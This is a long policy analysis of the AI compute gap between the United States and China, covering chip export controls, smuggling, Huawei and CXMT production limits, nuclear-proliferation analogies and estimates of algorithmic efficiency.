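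The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, brought this gap to Washington's attention, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By August, an American agency was mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips overseas. The chips can also help Chinese companies after training. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the same American-equipped data centres let Chinese models reach customers worldwide.

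The Commerce Department's response took effect on 19 November. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner needs a licence too. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

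A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or to their subsidiaries, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The department also says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

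Morrison Foerster explain that the rule counts compute as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, either at one data centre or across several linked to work as a whole. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the 8-bit speed in the earlier example, one B300 scores 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 chips. It is lower at the chip's 4-bit speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about six years on 330 B300s.

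So the rule lets Chinese companies rent enough compute for small experiments or a modest service, but far too little to train a frontier model. Limiting total compute is more sensible than limiting each chip, because customers can't get around the limit by substituting many weak chips for a strong one.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes it as a threat to tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. Some suppliers have already acted on it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused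 loans for related projects. These businesses expect the rule to be enforced, but they could change their minds if licences turn out to be easy to get.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Nobody publishes reliable figures for smuggled chips, so researchers infer them from gaps in other records. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment uses between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, that is about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The total would be similar in scale to what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

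The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is trade statistics. The value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But some shipments averaged between $350,000 and $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI hardware can explain. They put the value at $11 billion or more for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a similar figure of $10 billion for restricted chips in Chinese hands.

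At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, more than six times the fleet in the three-week example. The true number of AI chips could be lower if ordinary servers make up much of the value, or higher because trade statistics miss anything that smugglers disguise well. SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data, bases its larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts partly on private sources that outsiders can't check. Even if the true figure is half that, smuggling has supplied enough compute for several frontier training runs at once. The trade figures don't show whether any one developer could gather enough of those chips in one place.

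The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that American officials were investigating for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau in charge, and held off for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers can't freely sell to. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was among those pressing the department to act.

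The delay became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive whom reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes the affair as part of Huang's longer effort to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing while continuing to sell to China. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after eleven days, and he then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. ChinaTechNews reports that he also said he had not believed the executive was a spy and had not given her confidential information.

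The allegations against Megaspeed are unproven, but whether or not they are true, the episode suggests that a large supplier could slow an investigation of its own customer with a phone call or a letter. The new rule came out of this distrust. The press release announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department.

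### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium has projected how much the compute gap could change under two policies. In the first, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, Congress and the administration enforce the controls on renting, stop most smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Both projections depend on whether Chinese factories raise their output of AI chips. The table gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

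| | Deals with China | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip output grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group finds that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. Unless that increase comes mostly from American growth, rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s together supply about half of the compute that Chinese firms would have without strict enforcement. This is consistent with Blablová and Rahman's judgement, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

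Losing half its compute would slow a developer but not stop it. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which the rate of research progress scales with compute to the power of 0.45, halving a follower's compute cuts its rate of progress by about 27 percent. This estimate depends on the formula being right, and it leaves out the follower's customers, who would have to share a smaller fleet with its researchers.

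Rhodium doesn't expect either policy to be adopted in full. Washington worries about Chinese retaliation, and the people advising Trump on technology keep changing, so the United States will more likely restrict enough to push Beijing towards self-reliance but not enough to get the full benefit. The projections should be read as the ends of a wide range, with the ratio for 2030 running from 3 to 17.

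### Would tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huang objects that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and that they waste the chance to keep China dependent on American ones. He has also said that China has made enormous progress and is "right behind us". Wessner (2026) expresses a milder doubt in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepting that controls can delay China but denying that they can secure a lasting lead without sustained investment in American innovation.

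People who want tighter controls care a great deal about the delay. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many other "tech hawks" as believing that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead. If so, a few years of delay could be worth more than any number of later chip sales. They add that the United States can slow its own AI development for the sake of safety only if China is slowed as well. Anthropic argues in a paper on possible futures for 2028 that democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid squandering it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a reason that doesn't depend on a decisive moment: even if Chinese models match American ones on benchmarks, the country with far more chips can put its models to far more use.

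Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them.

In Rhodium's table for 2030, the compute gap is 5 to 1 both with deals and slow growth in Chinese chip output, and with strict enforcement and fast growth. Huang's argument therefore depends on strict enforcement being what turns slow growth into fast growth. If it is, the controls make no difference to the gap in 2030, although the gap would have been wider before then. If Chinese output would grow at the same rate either way, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with between 40 and 70 percent less compute relative to the United States.

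The evidence so far points towards the second case, though not decisively. IFP argue that Beijing will probably keep up demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules whatever Washington does, and that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, can't make enough to meet existing demand. If so, American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese ones. Beijing's rationing of H200 imports is good evidence for this, because it shows that Beijing has already decided not to depend on American chips, even those it is allowed to buy. Huang could plausibly answer that the earlier controls led Beijing to that decision, but that would be an argument against the 2022 policy, and selling more chips now wouldn't reverse the decision.

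### How the chip market compares with fissile material

Compute is much easier to get than fissile material ever was, because there is a market in chips. None of the first four nuclear followers could buy plutonium or rent an enrichment plant. Later states sometimes got fissile material from abroad. Iraq's stock from France and Russia is a fair parallel to a rented data centre, since in both cases the supplier allowed one use and the customer intended another, but it was enough for perhaps one bomb. Chinese developers have obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through a mix of purchase, rental and smuggling, and according to Rhodium they would still have a twelfth of the American total if all three stopped.

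The November rule narrows the difference. It holds suppliers responsible for what their customers do, singles out countries where diversion is likely and sets a quantity above which officials want to know who is using the compute. That threshold, 12 million units of processing performance, serves a similar purpose to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. But it is less well founded, because it is a policy choice that will mean less as training methods improve.

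The controls also cover fewer countries than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member outside the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for chips was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it. A follower in Paris or Tokyo can still buy as many chips as it can afford, so for most of the world access to compute still depends on capital.

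For Chinese developers, compute partly resembles fissile material. Controls have made large amounts of foreign compute slow, risky and uncertain to obtain, and it could become scarcer within months if the United States enforces the November rule. The longer the controls hold, the more a Chinese follower's compute depends on what Chinese factories can produce. Rhodium's estimates for 2030 depend more on the output of those factories than on anything else.

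## Can a follower make its own chips?

AI chips are mass-produced. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million in 2026 and Huawei another 1.5 million. If chips are a commodity, any country with enough money and engineers can learn to make them, and a follower cut off from the market only has to wait while it builds a factory.

But a product made by the million can still come from very few factories. Advanced processors depend on TSMC and ASML, and three other companies make nearly all the special memory placed next to the processors. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts their revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron (rounding brings the total above 100). A country that loses access to one of these suppliers has to learn to make what that supplier made.

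### From design to package

The first step is design, in which engineers decide how to arrange a chip's circuits. Several Chinese companies do this, including Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba.

The second step is fabrication. A factory uses patterned light to print the circuits onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, onto each die. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of tighter export controls, Feith (2026) credits American and Dutch coordination since 2019 with keeping this technology from China.

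SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, therefore uses an older kind of light and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is now adopting. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC when printing similarly fine patterns.

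Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the relation is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres. By this formula, if half of the larger dies worked, about two thirds of the smaller ones would. A smaller die has less room for circuits, but Epoch thinks the higher yield is the likely reason for the change.

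The third step is memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks memory dies on top of one another so that a lot of data can sit close to the processor. Packaging, the last step, puts the processor dies and the memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory. Since SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to improve its chips mainly by putting more silicon into each package. Mistakes then waste more silicon, because a failed package can ruin all the good parts inside it.

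### Why memory is the current limit

SMIC can probably print more processor dies than Huawei can use. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 40 percent of them work, one wafer supplies 56 good dies, enough for 28 Ascend 950s. Making 1.5 million of these chips in a year would take about 4,500 wafers a month. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece that argues China is succeeding, puts SMIC at 45,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC has other customers and those figures may be too high, but a tenth of the 2025 figure would be enough.

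Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. It also estimates that little of the best memory for Huawei's chips this year comes from China.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
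|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing the answer. This is a sensible way to work around a shortage, though the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

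Reports from the autumn suggest that Epoch's 240,000 may be too high. The main Chinese memory company, CXMT, has started making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa cites a Reuters report from late October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with Huawei-branded HBM but hadn't said who made the memory. CXMT may have supplied an older type, or some of the memory may be foreign.

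The shortage has also raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000 and calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, with the B300 still at about $40,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

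### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million. Nvidia makes four times as many chips, and each has nearly seven times the computing power on average, so Huawei's total is slightly under 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, it would be 6 percent.

The totals in B300-equivalents depend on the numerical precision used to compare chips. At its fast 4-bit speed, a B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s, which gives about 260,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.8 million for Nvidia. At the 8-bit speeds used in the earlier training example, a B300 is worth only 2.3 H100s, and Huawei's total rises to about 390,000. Feith's testimony in June cited an earlier IFP estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, against 6.89 million for American production. Epoch's September estimate for Huawei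 is substantially higher than IFP's, but it is still a small fraction of Nvidia's total.

Even 260,000 B300-equivalents is more than seven times as many as a developer would need to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. So on paper, China already produces enough chips in a year for a large training run, but dozens of developers share them and also need them to serve customers. Huawei's software for programming its chips is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

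Huawei's strongest area may be connecting chips. Nvidia links 72 of its current chips so that any one can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system that does this with 384 chips, over slower links, and is about to ship one with 8,192. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so performance depends on keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Some kinds of model suit this arrangement well, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well the system works in general.

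Chinese factories have also mattered more than some people expected at the start of the year. One early forecast was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, excluding rented chips. About 60 percent would be legally imported H200s, about 25 percent domestically produced Ascends, and the rest smuggled chips or Ascends made abroad through intermediaries. The legal imports would have amounted to more than 400,000 H200s. Feith testified that none had arrived by April, and the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received by August are less than 5 percent of that number. By contrast, Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output is at least three times what the forecast implied for domestic Ascends, although about a third of those chips contain foreign memory.

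### Chip factories and enrichment plants

For a country trying to make its own chips, a chip factory is a better comparison to an enrichment plant than a data centre is. The country has to build this large and difficult installation before it can produce any advanced compute of its own, just as a state with no outside supplier had to build an enrichment plant or a reactor before it could have fissile material. A data centre is the closest equivalent for a developer that already has chips.

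A chip factory takes about as long to get running as the plutonium plant in the invented example. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed more than four years to start production. Chips are harder to make than fissile material because of the equipment inside the factory. Kemp estimates that simple home-grown centrifuges took about two years to develop. China has been without ASML's best chipmaking machines since at least 2019, and Epoch thinks China probably won't have its own until after 2030.

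The difference is partly that a chip's quality depends more on the machine that makes it. Uranium from a crude centrifuge works as well in a bomb as uranium from an excellent one, provided that both reach the same enrichment, so a state can use a centrifuge design from the 1960s. A crude lithography machine makes worse chips, and their weaknesses affect everything built with them. A country can use more of these chips to compensate, as Huawei does, but each one needs its own memory, packaging and electricity.

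Both kinds of plant also depend on skill that people mostly acquire by running one. For chips, yield is a rough measure of that skill. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70, it would get 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. Some of that gap comes from worse equipment rather than inexperience. But even with every machine it needs, CXMT could spend years producing mostly scrap, much as Iraq had the money to enrich uranium but lacked the organisation to do it.

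Chipmaking depends more on foreign equipment than building centrifuges did. Kemp thinks nearly all states could build centrifuges from materials that export controls can't stop. Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing from Japan, the Netherlands and the overseas operations of American companies. This gives exporting countries unusual influence over Chinese factories, and they have used only part of it. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories to make its chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's older Ascend 910B, and that these dies went to shell companies after export controls had taken effect.

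An advanced chip factory is easy to find because it is very large, has few possible equipment suppliers, and its owner has no legal reason to hide it, since no treaty forbids making chips. It is harder to tell what the factory makes. A memory company can switch wafers from ordinary computer memory to HBM, much as the operator of an enrichment plant can switch from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium. CXMT already has about 10 percent of the world market for ordinary memory by revenue, so it has plenty of wafers to switch. If outsiders can't tell who made the HBM in a chip that Huawei openly sells, they would probably struggle to monitor a factory that was trying to conceal its output.

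On most of these points, a chip factory is harder for a follower to reproduce than an enrichment plant. But chips can cross borders much more easily than enriched uranium, which is why Chinese developers have kept building models with Nvidia chips while their own industry catches up.

### Will Chinese factories catch up by 2030?

Epoch expects the bottlenecks to last, but not to stay in the same place. It imagines Huawei with only Chinese HBM and divides the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

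gap in compute produced = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In this projection, the Chinese memory maker CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and its yields improve. Yet the total gap only halves, because Nvidia's chips get much better at using each gigabyte. Memory is still the slightly larger part of the gap in 2028, but by then the main constraint on Huawei has begun to shift towards its Ascend processor, which is weak partly because China lacks advanced lithography.

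The projection underestimates Huawei in one respect, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR. Epoch also tries more generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If China instead expanded its memory industry faster than analysts expect, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be far more than 880,000, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

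Others give more weight to how fast China is building. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls it the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the industry, from raw materials to applications. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report's claim that the controls themselves helped. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says CXMT could mass-produce the memory in 2027. RealClearMarkets expects SMIC's expansion to yield millions of AI chips a year.

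The best evidence for optimism about Chinese chip production may come from a skeptical paper. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested its case against the "very aggressive" assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. Skeptics have underestimated Chinese chip production before and could be doing so again. But Huawei reached that number largely with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and it can't count on getting either in such quantities again.

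Some of the optimistic claims are also compatible with a very large gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast about market share, and Chinese companies could supply 90 percent of a small market if Beijing and Washington between them kept most foreign chips out. Wafer counts have a similar problem, because SMIC could make millions of processors that Huawei has no memory for. The most hopeful projection of the gap itself that doesn't rely on continued access to American chips is probably Rhodium Group's, which assumes strict controls and fast growth in Chinese output and puts the gap at 5 to 1 in 2030. That would close much of the gap. Rhodium counts the chips available to all Chinese firms, while Epoch counts one company's yearly production, so their estimates are closer than they seem.

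Epoch's account seems stronger up to about 2028, because it traces the scarce part through to finished chips and the autumn's news about CXMT was, if anything, worse than Epoch had assumed. Its figures for 2030 are much rougher, and Epoch calls its best case a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A breakthrough in Chinese lithography would make those figures wrong, though factories would still have to install the new machines and then work through years of poor yields.

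### A moving target

A state that began a nuclear programme in 1955 needed roughly as much plutonium for its first bomb as one that began in 1945. That amount didn't rise as the established nuclear powers built hydrogen bombs and thousands of warheads, so every kilogram from even a slow, old-fashioned plant brought a newcomer closer to its first weapon.

A chipmaker that wants to match Nvidia has to reach a level of performance that keeps rising. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so it is about four years behind. The same lag in years means a larger gap in performance when the leader improves faster. If the leader's chips double in speed every two years, a follower four years behind has chips a quarter as fast, but if they double every year, the follower's chips are a sixteenth as fast. Something like this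 is happening now. Epoch puts Nvidia's B300 at nearly 7 times the speed of the Ascend 950 and expects Nvidia's advantage to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei has responded by raising its own targets. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch's research, reports that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September, with a sevenfold improvement over the next two generations instead of the fourfold one used in the full report. A chip seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 would roughly match the B300, which Nvidia was already selling in 2025. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' projection assumes that Huawei's production grows fivefold between 2025 and 2027, but Huawei's total computing power still falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

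How much this matters depends on the follower's goal. Epoch projects that in 2028 Huawei will make about a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese memory, several times the fleet in the three-week example. By then, domestic chips could be enough for a Chinese developer to repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which is a fixed target like 8 kilograms of plutonium. But a developer trying to match whatever the leader trains in 2028 would be competing with a country whose largest chip designer makes a hundred times as many H100-equivalents as Huawei.

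## How far do better algorithms reduce the compute a follower needs?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP yields a better model every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of calculation. A follower that only wants to reach the leader's present level can therefore wait until doing so takes less compute. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls both to chips that do more calculation per dollar and to better methods that need less calculation.

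Nuclear followers benefited mainly from cheaper production of fissile material. The centrifuge made enriched uranium cheaper, but a bomb still needed about as much of it. Weapon designers did save some material. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and later designs that squeezed the material with explosives needed a fraction of that. But physics limits such savings. By a middling estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen sixfold every year. If the 8 kilograms of plutonium in the IAEA's planning figure had shrunk at that rate, a state could have made a bomb from about a gram after five years.

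### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If a model used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a new method produces an equally good one with 10²⁵, efficiency has tripled. Researchers would say that 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method amounts to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of "effective compute". The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because the measured gains also include those from better training data.

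To estimate the yearly gain from better algorithms, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Developers usually keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare across years because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this relation:

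score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and the slope depends on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The estimated capability is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

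The next step separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so using ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. The number b represents the quality of the recipe, and it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute. This gives the headline result that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

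The weak point is k, which was estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4 times, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. The gain is larger when k is lower because compute then adds less to capability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, and their full range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50 times.

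### Slower and faster estimates

An older study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in models up to 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. It left out post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares that figure with two similar ones: a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 times a year based on the prices of open models.

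Anson Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he puts the gain at around 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Published estimates for pre-training run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and one critic has argued that an earlier paper of his could have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. His simplest check compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

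These studies measure how quickly methods improve in general. For a follower, it matters more how quickly the least training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, gives a 60-fold fall. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

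The rate for catching up could well be faster than the rate for the frontier, since the best methods for making a modest model with little compute need not be the ones that produce the strongest model. Ho and colleagues got 9 times a year instead of 6 when they followed the models with the best training methods, whatever their capability. Part of MIRI's larger figure may also come from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one's outputs, whereas Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data. One unusual model can also easily distort a trend fitted to a handful of record-setters, and Epoch AI notes that this approach has sometimes produced implausible rates like 30,000 times a year. I therefore treat 16 times a year as a plausible rate for catching up and 60 as an upper guess.

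### What Anthropic disclosed

The best recent evidence that methods matter comes from a leader, Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, some Claude models that had pushed the frontier forward were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute involved, and in many cases the models used "considerably less" (quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). backslashN adds that Anthropic confirmed the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov comments there that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the original training of one line of mid-sized Claude models.

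Kaplan's post suggests that some of the gains come from better reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's capability a good deal without a better pre-trained model. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The older estimates of efficiency leave out this kind of progress.

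Compute is still important to Anthropic, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if most of the compute goes into finding the methods and relatively little into using them, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI.

A follower with Anthropic's methods could repeat the training of most 2026 Claude models on the 35,000 B300-equivalents in the three-week example. If its methods were a year behind and efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would need 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an equally good model, which would take the same chips eighteen weeks. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

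McCandlish also said that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the training threshold at which regulation applies to large developers, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, regulators would have to cut the threshold tenfold again about every fifteen months to keep covering the same capabilities. The IAEA has never had to make repeated cuts like this for plutonium.

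### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Pilz and colleagues explain why followers can keep reaching old capabilities without ever catching up. They imagine a large investor in compute, a smaller company and an individual, who all get the same improvement in efficiency. A given capability now takes less investment, so the smaller company can train a model that only the large investor could train before (the access effect). A given investment also buys more capability, so the large investor can train a model that nobody could train before (the performance effect). Some years later even the individual can afford the original capability, but by then the other two have more capable models.

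Whether the leader's continuing advantage matters depends on what the follower wants to do. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a leader gains almost nothing by improving on that. Where further improvement adds so little, the performance effect fades and followers catch up. But in share trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. A government that wants a model to find weaknesses in a rival's software is probably in a similar contest, because the rival will use its best model to repair them.

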